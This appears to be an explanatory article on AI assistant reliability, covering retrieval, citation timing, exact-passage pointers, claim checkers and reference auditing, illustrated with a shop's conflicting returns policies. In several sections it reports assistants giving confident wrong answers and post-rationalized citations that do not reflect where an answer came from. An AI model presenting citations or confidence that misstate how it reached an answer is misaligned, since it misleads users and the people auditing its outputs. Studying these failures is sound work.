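# Making AI assistants more reliable and better sourced, and testing claims that they have improved

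## What it means for an assistant to be reliable, auditable and source-supported

An AI assistant is a software product that answers questions or carries out tasks. Its core is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The assistant also includes the search function, the documents it can access, any tools (such as an order lookup), the checks that run on a draft answer, and the screen where the user reads the result. So two products can use the same model and still differ considerably in how far users can depend on them.

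A reliable assistant does its job dependably. An auditable one leaves records that let an outsider work out how it produced an answer. An answer is source-supported if the documents it cites bear it out. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid when the model, the documents or the tools change. This is engineering practice and falls short of certification, in which an independent body formally states that a product, process or organisation meets a standard.

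### The path of a question

Suppose an online shop called Brindle Tools runs an assistant on its help page. The shop's document folder holds the current returns policy, in force since 1 March 2026, which gives customers 30 days from delivery to return unused goods. The folder also still holds the outdated 2024 policy, which allowed 60 days, and a page on delivery times that doesn't mention returns. A customer asks, "How long do I have to send back a drill I haven't used?"

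The assistant first searches for relevant documents or passages and passes them to the model before or while it answers. This step is called retrieval, and engineers call the combination of retrieval and answering retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research products by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), compares answering with retrieval to an open-book exam and answering without it to a closed-book one. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, so it may give a realistic but wrong year for an obscure court case. The search can match keywords or compare meaning. Either method would probably find both of Brindle's policies, since their wording is nearly the same.

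The information supplied with each passage also matters. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, uses the example of an employee handbook given to the model with a fixed identifier, the date of its last update and numbered lines. Without the date, a model has little basis for choosing between conflicting policies.

Searching the open web involves more steps. According to OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool, a reasoning model (one that generates intermediate working before its answer) can run a search, open a page, look for something within the page, and search again if the results fall short. It can also answer without searching. Google likewise warns developers that a model given its search tool will not necessarily use it every time.

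The model then drafts an answer from the question, the passages and the developer's instructions, adding markers that link sentences to passage identifiers. Ordinary software can check whether each marker matches a passage the model received. In the documentation for its *Citations* feature, Anthropic guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer to a supplied document. This rules out citations to made-up documents, but a citation could still point to the wrong supplied document, such as Brindle's page on delivery times.

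Catching that mistake requires a checker, a program or model that tests claims against the sources before the user sees the answer. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. If the check fails, the assistant can redraft the answer or abstain, which means declining to answer in whole or in part. Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour when the system detects that support is lacking.

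The product then turns the citation markers into links. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to make the citations clearly visible and clickable. The developer may also store a record, which should include more than the customer sees. For example, OpenAI's search tool can return every URL the model consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations.

### Four properties that come apart

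People who call an answer "good" may mean that it is true, that the cited source supports it, that the assistant would answer the same way again, or that an outsider could reconstruct how the assistant produced it. An answer from Brindle's assistant can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other three.

| What the assistant does with the drill question | True | Source supports it | Same on every run | Outsider can reconstruct it |
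|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "30 days" with a link to the delivery page; other runs give other answers; no records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Answers "60 days" with a link to the 2024 policy; other runs give other answers; no records | No | Yes | No | No |
| Answers "14 days" with a link to the delivery page on every run; no records | No | No | Yes | No |
| Answers "14 days" with a link to the delivery page; other runs give other answers; full records on file | No | No | No | Yes |

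Even a conscientious reader can miss an error like the one in the "60 days" answer, because the number does appear in the linked source. Magesh and colleagues found a similar error in 2024, when LexisNexis's research assistant, Lexis+ AI, answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled two years earlier. The linked case was real and still good law, but the answer relied on its description of *Casey*. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. In that example, no single component fails in a way that testing it alone would detect.

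*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition of source support. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The reader may have to make a simple inference. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't mention his age. The statement must also make sense by itself, so the reader first expands "he was 25" to "George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out". The definition deliberately excludes truth and source quality, so a 2024 policy that gives customers 60 days supports the statement "customers have 60 days" whether or not the statement is true.

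Consistency, which means getting the same outcome each time a task is run, is just as separate from truth. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times and counting successes. A task scores 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, so the assistant that always answers "14 days" scores 1. The measure registers only success or failure, so a help desk that wrongly told one customer 14 days and the next 60 would also score 1.

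To reconstruct how an assistant produced an answer, an outsider needs an audit trail that stores the question, the retrieved passages, the versions of the model and its instructions, the draft and the results of any checks. Even a complete trail, which shows the passages the model received and the one it cited, does not prove that the cited passage influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can generate "Berlin" from its training alone and then cite a document that agrees, which produces the same output as taking the answer from the document.

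Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for post-rationalized citations using a method adapted from Wallat and colleagues. They gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the five passages. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims, compared with 3% on a fourth set drawn from other web pages.

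Khan and Bhuyan sum this up as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions, which seems a little strong. The test measures how easily a planted phrase diverts a citation in a 7-billion-parameter model that could not run its own searches. It therefore doesn't give a rate for commercial assistants. Still, the Ledger case shows that a tidy citation may not record where an answer came from.

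### How answers fail

The most notorious failure is the invented source. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or journal. Both kinds can look correct. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an invented reference has the right format, suits its context and is nearly impossible to tell from a real one without looking it up. Many people evidently do not check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Pan and colleagues mention a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently AI-generated.

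Web addresses have the same problem, even in products that can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten models and research agents, all since superseded. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, also had no copy from any date, and the paper counts these links as invented. A dead link to a page that once existed suggests a stale search index, while an address that never existed suggests that the model made it up. But the archive has gaps, so a real page that it missed and that has since gone offline is wrongly counted as invented. Rao and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, although this error would make the share of invented links too high.

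A model can produce a fluent reference without ever having had the paper because it is trained to continue text plausibly and does not consult a stored collection of papers. References follow a regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title with the right keywords, a journal and page numbers, so each part can be likely given the parts before it even if the whole matches no real paper. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. One reference it returned combined author names, part of a title and a journal that seem to come from different real publications, and its volume and page numbers matched no publication.

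Niimi then had the model generate 100 computer-science references without a search tool. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper at all. Accuracy rose with the work's citation count, which Niimi uses as a stand-in for how often its details appeared in the training text. Beyond roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. So a correct reference does not prove that the model had access to the paper either, because the reference may have been common in the training text. The sample is small and comes from one model in one field, and other models would presumably have other thresholds, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers.

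A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because the link works. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a real case decided by another judge. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true in the narrow sense that the link led to a real case. The company has since released a second generation of the product. Such errors lower citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.

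Sometimes a claim has no source because the model skipped the search or put its links on the wrong words. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer about how long a character in *The Choice* spent in a coma. It had links on the word "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", which was what the user had asked for. Missing links like this lower citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by the sources they cite.

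An assistant can give a wrong answer in a confident tone. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which led to the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Tone is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because common training methods reward guessing over admitting ignorance. An assistant's stated confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of answers that turn out to be correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

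The last problem is that an assistant may answer the same question differently on different days. A customer may read 30 days on Monday and 60 on Thursday, because language models choose their words partly at random or because someone changed the model or the folder in between. Suppose two assistants each get 90 out of 100 questions right on a typical day. If one always fails on the same ten, the shop can route those to a person, but it can't do that with the other if the ten change unpredictably each day.

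Gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Accuracy rose clearly over that period, but a combined score for consistency, tolerance of changed conditions and predictability of failure rose only a little.

A claimed gain is a statement that a changed assistant does better than its predecessor on a stated measure. Average accuracy alone is not enough to test it, because the average can rise while citations get worse, or while the new version sometimes fails on questions that the old version always answered correctly.

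## Finding sources and attaching them to claims

An assistant that answers from documents can cite only the passages that retrieval gives it, so a retrieval mistake carries through to the answer and its links. Brindle's three documents would fit in full in a model's input, but a shop with thousands of manuals, policies and product pages has to pick a handful of passages for each question, and it can lose the right one at any step.

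### From a document collection to a few passages

Engineers first split the documents into passages, so that a search for one rule doesn't return a forty-page manual. Wallat and colleagues cut Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and put the page's title at the head of each. Without the title, a passage that begins "Customers have 30 days" could belong to any policy. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), a system that adds sources to finished text, used windows of four sentences and broke them at headings. Any cut can still separate a rule from its exception. If Brindle's policy gave 30 days in one paragraph and excluded clearance goods in the next, a split between the two would leave a clear, current passage that wrongly implied the 30 days covered clearance goods. Scanned pages can be lost even before the split, because they may have no extractable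 text. Anthropic warns developers that its citation feature cannot cite a PDF without it.

Indexing prepares the passages for fast search. A keyword index lists the passages in which each word occurs. A vector index stores each passage as a long list of numbers, computed by a model so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Either index is a copy that can go out of date. If Brindle edits its returns policy and nobody rebuilds the index, the search still returns the old text.

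The standard keyword method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well for part numbers and names, but it can miss a policy about "returns" when the customer asks about "sending back" a drill. Vector search handles synonyms better but tends to miss small differences that matter, such as the number and the year that distinguish Brindle's two policies.

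Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) does this with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, a passage earns 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the system adds the two scores. A passage that comes first by keyword and twelfth by vector scores 1/61 + 1/72, or about 0.0303. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317, so it ranks higher. Favoring passages that both searches find is usually sensible, but it can give a low rank to a passage that only one of them could find.

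The wording of the search query, which a model often writes, also affects which sources are found. Gao and colleagues give the example of a draft that claimed California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article repeating the claim. A search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

A slower model then re-ranks the candidate passages, comparing each with the question in more detail than was practical in the first search. Wallat and colleagues re-ranked the top 30 passages from BM25 and gave the best five to the model that wrote the answer. Re-ranking could move a passage from 28th place into the top five, but it couldn't recover one that BM25 had ranked below 30th.

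None of these steps shows which of Brindle's policies is in force, so the shop has to store dates and status with each document and filter on them. Sorting by file date is a poor substitute, since someone may have re-saved the 2024 policy last week. But a strict filter can remove the right answer, because a customer who bought a drill before 1 March 2026 may still have rights under the old policy.

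Filtering by authority means limiting the search to sources that someone has judged trustworthy. RARR's design allows this, but Gao and colleagues leave the judgement to the user. Even a reputable page can lead to a wrong correction. RARR started with a correct statement that the police series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed the network to MeTV. A date filter or a list of trusted sites might not have prevented this error.

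Finally, the system places the surviving passages in the model's input, which requires choosing how much of each to include. Chaganti tested this with a small, 4-billion-parameter model that ran on a laptop and wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, using a fixed collection of 1,062 papers and documents. When the model received 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%. Most of the gain came with the first 400 extra characters.

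Longer extracts did not improve the choice of sources. For each question, Chaganti had a list of the papers cited in a real article on the subject. All of them were in the collection, but the search returned fewer than half, so the model cited only about 40% at any extract length. Longer extracts can't make up for papers that the search missed. This is a single-author preprint about one small model, and an automatic scorer judged the support for claims. A brief could also be well sourced without matching another article's reference list. Chaganti mentions earlier work in which longer extracts made citations worse, so the best length probably has to be found by testing each system.

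### Citing while drafting, before it or after it

The most common approach is to have the model write citation markers as it drafts. A developer can ask for them in the instructions or train the model to produce them. According to *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), this needs only a single pass but depends on how precisely the model follows the required format. The model also has to choose each citation based on the evidence and the words written so far.

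Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had the model select its evidence before writing. The model first copies relevant excerpts word for word from the source documents, and software discards any excerpt it cannot find in them. The model then groups the excerpts, one group per planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The excerpts serve as the citations, so nobody has to look for sources afterwards.

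They compared quoting first with citing while drafting, using an early version of Google's Gemini for both. On questions that needed a long answer, human raters found 94.4% of sentences fully supported when the model quoted first, against 87.6% when it cited as it drafted. On summaries of several documents, quoting first did worse, at 79.9% against 89.3%.

The summary result is partly due to the drafting baseline citing whole documents, which are more likely than short quotations to contain every detail of a sentence. Of the 109 sentences that raters marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often within a sentence or so of the quotation. Raters also checked the short quotations faster, taking 35 seconds instead of 59 on the questions and 22 instead of 47 on the summaries. But the method needs several calls to the model, which makes it slower and more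 expensive. The Gemini version is long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the tradeoff between a citation that is easy to check and one that covers everything doesn't depend on the model.

The remaining option is to draft first and look for sources afterwards. RARR turns a finished draft into a series of questions and searches the web for each one. It then uses a model to check whether the best passage agrees with the draft, and edits the draft only where they disagree. In one worked example from its instructions, the draft claims that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. A search finds an article that gives about two hours, so the system changes only the number.

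Editing raised the share of sentences that human raters found fully supported from 35% to 43% in factual answers by PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and preserved the original intent 90% of the time. An older editing system reached 48% but preserved the intent in only 16% of cases, often because it reduced the passage to one sentence. An editing system can always raise its support score by deleting what it cannot source, so the score means little without a measure of how much of the original remains.

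RARR has the opposite fault of tending to keep claims for which it found no evidence. It also does not update conclusions that depend on a claim it has corrected. In one case it changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Later work still uses revision. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares RARR with a newer method, FIDES, and reports that revision improves the citation scores of both.

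### Does it matter when the citation is made?

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing sources during drafting with adding citations afterwards. It uses four test sets and the same 8-billion-parameter model for nearly every method. Its correctness score is the harmonic mean of citation precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. It also reports coverage, the share of the expected sources that appear in the answer. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that pair the model with an ordinary search.

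| Test items | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Expected sources present, citing during | Expected sources present, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| Questions on long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| Sentences from scientific papers (REASONS) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

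Citing afterwards included more of the expected sources on all four sets, though the difference on scientific papers was tiny. It was less correct on three of the four and took up to about six seconds longer per item. The trade-off was larger among the elaborate methods. On FEVER, the best of these that cites during drafting reached 94% correctness but included only 27% of the expected sources, while its counterpart that cites afterwards reached 77% correctness and included 74% of the sources.

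Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after drafting for high-stakes uses, and citing while drafting where precision matters most. Two librarians checked 100 answers for each method on each test set. On average, they found every claim backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% with citations made during drafting. But those averages pool different methods, some of which ran on only one or two test sets.

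A more basic problem is that the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet reports 88% recall for the FEVER method with 27% coverage and doesn't explain the gap. On ALCE, a method that cites afterwards without any search scores 88% for correctness, far above every method that does search. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that retrieval gives the most consistent gains on every set. The claim holds up well on FEVER, where adding a search raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing during drafting and from 21% to 67% for citing afterwards. These gains are much larger than any difference due to timing in the table's correctness columns, so a team with a weak search should probably improve it before considering when to cite.

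### Pointers to exact passages

A citation can identify a whole document or the exact position of a passage within it. Anthropic's Citations feature, launched in January 2025, gives exact positions. It splits each supplied document into sentences and passes them to the model, which writes its citations in a fixed internal format. Ordinary software then converts each citation into a document number, start and end positions, and the quoted text.

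In Anthropic's example, a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A claim about the sky is returned with a pointer to characters 20 to 36. Counting starts at zero and the end position is exclusive, so this range contains "The sky is blue." For PDFs, the pointer gives page numbers, and developers who want other units can supply their own blocks of text.

The quoted text comes from the document, not the model's memory, so the model can't misquote it. Anthropic's launch announcement (2025) included a customer's report that invented sources and formatting faults together fell from 10% to 0%. This is the customer's own figure, but it concerns the type of error that a valid pointer should remove. Anthropic also claimed up to 15% better "recall accuracy" than most custom-built solutions, based on internal tests.

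The pointer guarantees that the passage exists at that place in the supplied document, but not that the passage supports the claim. A checker that compares claims with passages can reject "30 days" when the pointer leads to the delivery page. It will accept "60 days" when the pointer leads to the outdated policy, unless it also checks which policy is current.

The feature also does not guarantee that a claim has a citation at all. Anthropic advises developers who use it to extract fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because neither is guaranteed. Prompting only for structured data may produce few citations or none. Developers can also attach a title and background notes to a document, which the model reads but cannot cite. If Brindle puts the date "in force since 1 March 2026" only in those notes, the date can affect the answer, but the customer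 will not see it in the cited text. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, remarked that the feature takes "quite a bit of assembly", and showing customers the date is one of the parts left to the developer.

### The source that supports an answer and the source that produced it

A source can support an answer even if the model didn't use it, as in the Berlin example. According to Wallat and colleagues, a citation reflects actual use only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement.

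The order of finding sources and writing partly determines whether a source could have influenced the answer. RARR searches for evidence after the draft is written, so its links cannot show where the original draft came from. If the model cites sources while drafting, a source can shape the sentence it supports. Selecting quotations first ties the source and sentence more closely because the model writes each sentence from those quotations, although the unsupported sentences in Slobodkin's results show that other material still gets in.

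For a customer who wants to know whether 30 days is right, a supporting passage may be enough. Brindle's engineers also need to predict how the assistant will answer when the policy changes. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the answer should change or the model should turn to other evidence. To test this, Brindle could put "45 days" in a test copy of the policy, with no other returns policy in the folder, and ask about the drill again. If the assistant still answers "30 days" and links to the altered page, the page was not the source of the answer.

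Wallat and colleagues instead tested whether irrelevant additions to a document attract citations. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. With its standard template, the model writes the answer once without citations and then again with them. The team took short phrases from its cited answers, typically two to four tokens long, pasted them into other documents and asked again. When the same phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else.

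The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is stronger than the test supports. A relevant document with the answer pasted into it is a fairly plausible source, so citing it on the second run doesn't prove that the model ignored its original source on the first. The 12% for random documents is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because it suggests that the model sometimes places citations by matching words, much as the smaller model did with the Batman cartoon.

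### Whether the source deserves belief

An assistant can retrieve a passage from the open web, use it and cite it exactly, and still pass on propaganda. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) examined the pages that four assistants cited in the second half of 2025. The researchers took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs, and put each to the assistants in six wordings. Half the wordings came from a user who wanted to verify the claim and half from one who already believed it. The researchers then looked up the cited sites, mainly in the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover about 8,000 sites.

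| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Chats citing a disinformation site | Average sources per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 8 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 14 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 20 |

With 20 sources per answer, even a rate of 2% meant that about one GPT-5 chat in seven included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited around 130 disinformation sources, and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's attitude made a small difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for users who wanted to verify a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it.

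Vykopal and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the answers. The pages supported 84.5% of GPT-5's factual statements, but only 75.5% of the statements had support from a site rated credible, a difference that checking for support alone would not reveal.

These figures come from unusual conditions, since every claim was a known falsehood with a published fact-check for the assistants to find. Between 16% and 35% of all citations went to fact-checking sites. Results could be worse for questions without a published rebuttal, though a question about drills attracts less propaganda. The credible and non-credible shares leave out unrated sites, and the ratings involve judgements about the press. GPT-5 did much better in the 58 chats, out of 600, in which it switched on its reasoning mode, with 85.8% credible citations against 69.8%. But because the system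 controlled when the mode came on, the questions that triggered it may have differed from the rest. More searching is not a reliable fix either, since it has sometimes gone with worse citations.

### How errors add up along the chain

Suppose Brindle measures its assistant and finds that the search returns the right passage for 90% of questions, that the model uses the passage correctly 95% of the time, and that it cites the passage correctly 97% of the time. Each figure looks respectable. If the stages fail independently, the share of answers that are right and rightly cited is

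0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83.

So at least one step fails for about one answer in six. Some of these answers may still be true, because the model can answer correctly from its training when the search fails, but the customer then lacks the right source.

The calculation also shows that effort is better spent on retrieval than on citation. Raising retrieval from 90% to 95% would lift the total to 87.5%, whereas perfect citation would lift it only to 85.5%.

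In practice, failures are rarely independent, since an oddly worded question can make both the search and the model fail. Suppose all three stages were measured on the same full set of questions. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, 90% of answers would pass all three. If no two failures fell on the same question, 100 − 10 − 5 − 3 = 82% would pass. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case.

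Brindle can avoid the assumption by measuring each stage only on the questions that passed the previous one. Multiplying the stages' success rates then gives the exact overall rate. Chaganti does this for two stages. The share of expected papers that the search found, multiplied by the share of those that the model cited, equals the share of all expected papers that the model cited.

Longer answers are harder to get completely right. If an answer makes five claims, and each independently has an 83% chance of having no faults, about 39% of such answers would have none. Claims in one answer often rest on the same passage and are right or wrong together, so the true figure would usually be higher, though still well short of 83%.

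## Checking each claim against its source before the answer is shown

A checker can catch some of the errors left by retrieval and drafting while the customer waits. It splits the draft into claims, pairs each claim with the passage cited for it, and checks whether the passage supports it. It then keeps the claim, rewrites it, adds a warning or deletes it.

Suppose Brindle's assistant drafts "You can return an unused drill within 30 days of delivery, and we'll pay the postage" and links to the current policy, which doesn't mention postage. The policy supports the claim about returns, so that claim stays. The assistant could delete the claim about postage, search for a page that covers it and redraft, or keep the claim with a note that the linked page doesn't confirm it.

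### Splitting the draft and pairing claims with passages

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a paper on small checking models, shows how a sentence that sounds right can contain an unsupported claim. According to a summary of an interview, some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The sentence makes four claims, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse about weather and rejected only the one about labor, so one of the four claims, that experts disagree about weather, is unsupported.

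Splitting also means replacing words such as "he" or "this" with what they refer to. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on examples from 14 public datasets in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Before testing, they discarded about 42% of the examples because a language model judged the statements ambiguous or unverifiable out of context. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" referred to.

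Tang and colleagues found that their checker did well on whole sentences without splitting them. But to delete only the half about postage, a product still has to identify which half failed.

To test a citation, the checker must compare the claim with only the cited passage. MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if any one of the supplied documents supports it, so "30 days" with a link to Brindle's delivery page would pass if the returns policy was also supplied. If a claim cites two sources, the checker needs both together. For example, "You have until 14 June" follows from the delivery date of 15 May in the order record and the 30-day rule in the policy, but not from either alone.

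### Checks that need no model

Ordinary software can do several checks with little computation. It can request each link and see whether a page comes back, though some sites block automated requests and others return an error page marked as a success. It can also search the cited document for a quotation, after standardizing spaces and quotation marks. An exact match proves that the words are there, but the next sentence may still qualify them.

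Software can also look for a claim's numbers in the passage. This would catch a claim of "14 days" that cites a policy giving 30. But it would wrongly flag the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, because the supporting passage gives only dates. It is therefore better to recheck a claim that fails this test than to reject it automatically.

Software can check a reference to a publication by looking up its title or identifier in a catalogue. It must then compare the other details, since a real identifier may belong to a different paper. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this for scientific references. The checker extracts the title, authors, venue, year and identifier, searches the web for matching records, and turns to scholarly catalogues if the web evidence is insufficient. A reference fails if no record exists or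 any field is inconsistent with the record. The rules allow for variations in how authors' names are written and for papers that first appeared as preprints.

To save time, the system first searches a memory of references it has already verified, and immediately passes a new reference if its similarity score with one of them is above 0.92. This shortcut looks risky because a reference with one altered author could be very similar to the genuine one.

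Shi and colleagues tested their system and several others on two sets of references. For the first, they made 2,500 faulty references by changing titles, authors or other details in clean catalogue entries. For the second, they collected 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from actual papers and scholarly records. Newer versions of the commercial models in the test have since come out.

| Checker | Faulty caught, constructed set | Correct wrongly flagged, constructed set | Faulty caught, collected set | Correct wrongly flagged, collected set |
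|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the correct references in one set and almost half in the other, so the paper's claim that the two sets are strongly consistent is hard to accept. The statistical test behind that claim compares only how many faulty references GPTZero caught, and leaves out its false alarms, which rose from 17% to 47%. The excellent figures for CiteAudit come from the people who built it. A team choosing a checker should probably try it on its own untidy references.

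False alarms matter when a flag has consequences. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of reference checkers, the machine-learning conference ICLR automatically screened its 2026 submissions and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references. The reported false-positive rate was significant. Even CiteAudit's flags on the collected set were wrong about a quarter of the time, because correct references far outnumbered faulty ones.

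### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents and customer service with 45 references. GPTZero, which sells a reference checker, examined them the following June. According to its report, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five references pointed accurately to real sources, 28 resembled real sources but had altered titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG looked up the references. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

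KPMG withdrew its report on agentic AI after UBS, Transport for London and other organizations disputed its claims about their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*.

Looking up the references would have exposed most of the bad ones, but not most of the bad claims. GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the text, and found that 12 did, seven did in part and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. One accurate reference led to a magazine article about UBS that didn't describe the AI agents in KPMG's case study. A catalogue check would pass that reference, so a person or a program still has to read the article.

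GPTZero, an interested party, says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, well above the 72% that Shi and colleagues measured. It acknowledges a higher rate of false alarms, because the tool flags anything it can't verify online.

### Models that judge support

An entailment model scores how well a passage supports a claim. The developer sets a threshold the score must exceed for the claim to pass, and MiniCheck normally uses 0.5. HHEM, from the retrieval company Vectara, scores answers from 0 (very likely a hallucination) to 1 (closely matches its source).

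Such a model can be small because it only has to compare texts, but it needs examples that can't be solved by matching words. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that proved it only when taken together. It then wrote one document that included both sentences and another version without one of them. The two documents look much alike, but only the first supports the claim. In Brindle's case, one sentence might give 30 days for standard returns and the other might class drills as standard goods. Without the second, the document no longer shows that the 30 days apply to drills.

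The team trained its models on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset. The best model had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy, and the team estimated that it cost 400 times less to run. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result doesn't show that a small checker can match today's large models.

Seo and colleagues compared a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with 12 general models. They used macro F1, which balances precision and recall separately for supported and unsupported claims, then averages the two results. OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7 with nine worked examples in its instructions, and MiniCheck scored 81.2. The gap was small on scientific claims (93.2 against 89.8) and much wider on a dataset that required complex reasoning over material such as financial tables (75.1 against 59.3). The small model might well be enough for checking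 answers against a plain returns policy.

They also found that 117 of the 1,749 examples used to score checkers had wrong labels and another 159 were ambiguous. One ambiguous example depended on whether the "Red Devils" and "United" were the same football club. It is reasonable to accept the claim based on outside knowledge of the nickname, or to reject it because the page doesn't explain the nickname. After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

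The cleaning may have favored large models somewhat, because people reviewed only examples where at least one of four large models disagreed with the original label. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but similar models remained in it. They also warn against applying their combined figure of roughly 16% to the full datasets. Still, a developer has to decide how much background knowledge a checker may use, and a few worked examples can show the checker what is allowed. Adding examples improved all but one of the general models.

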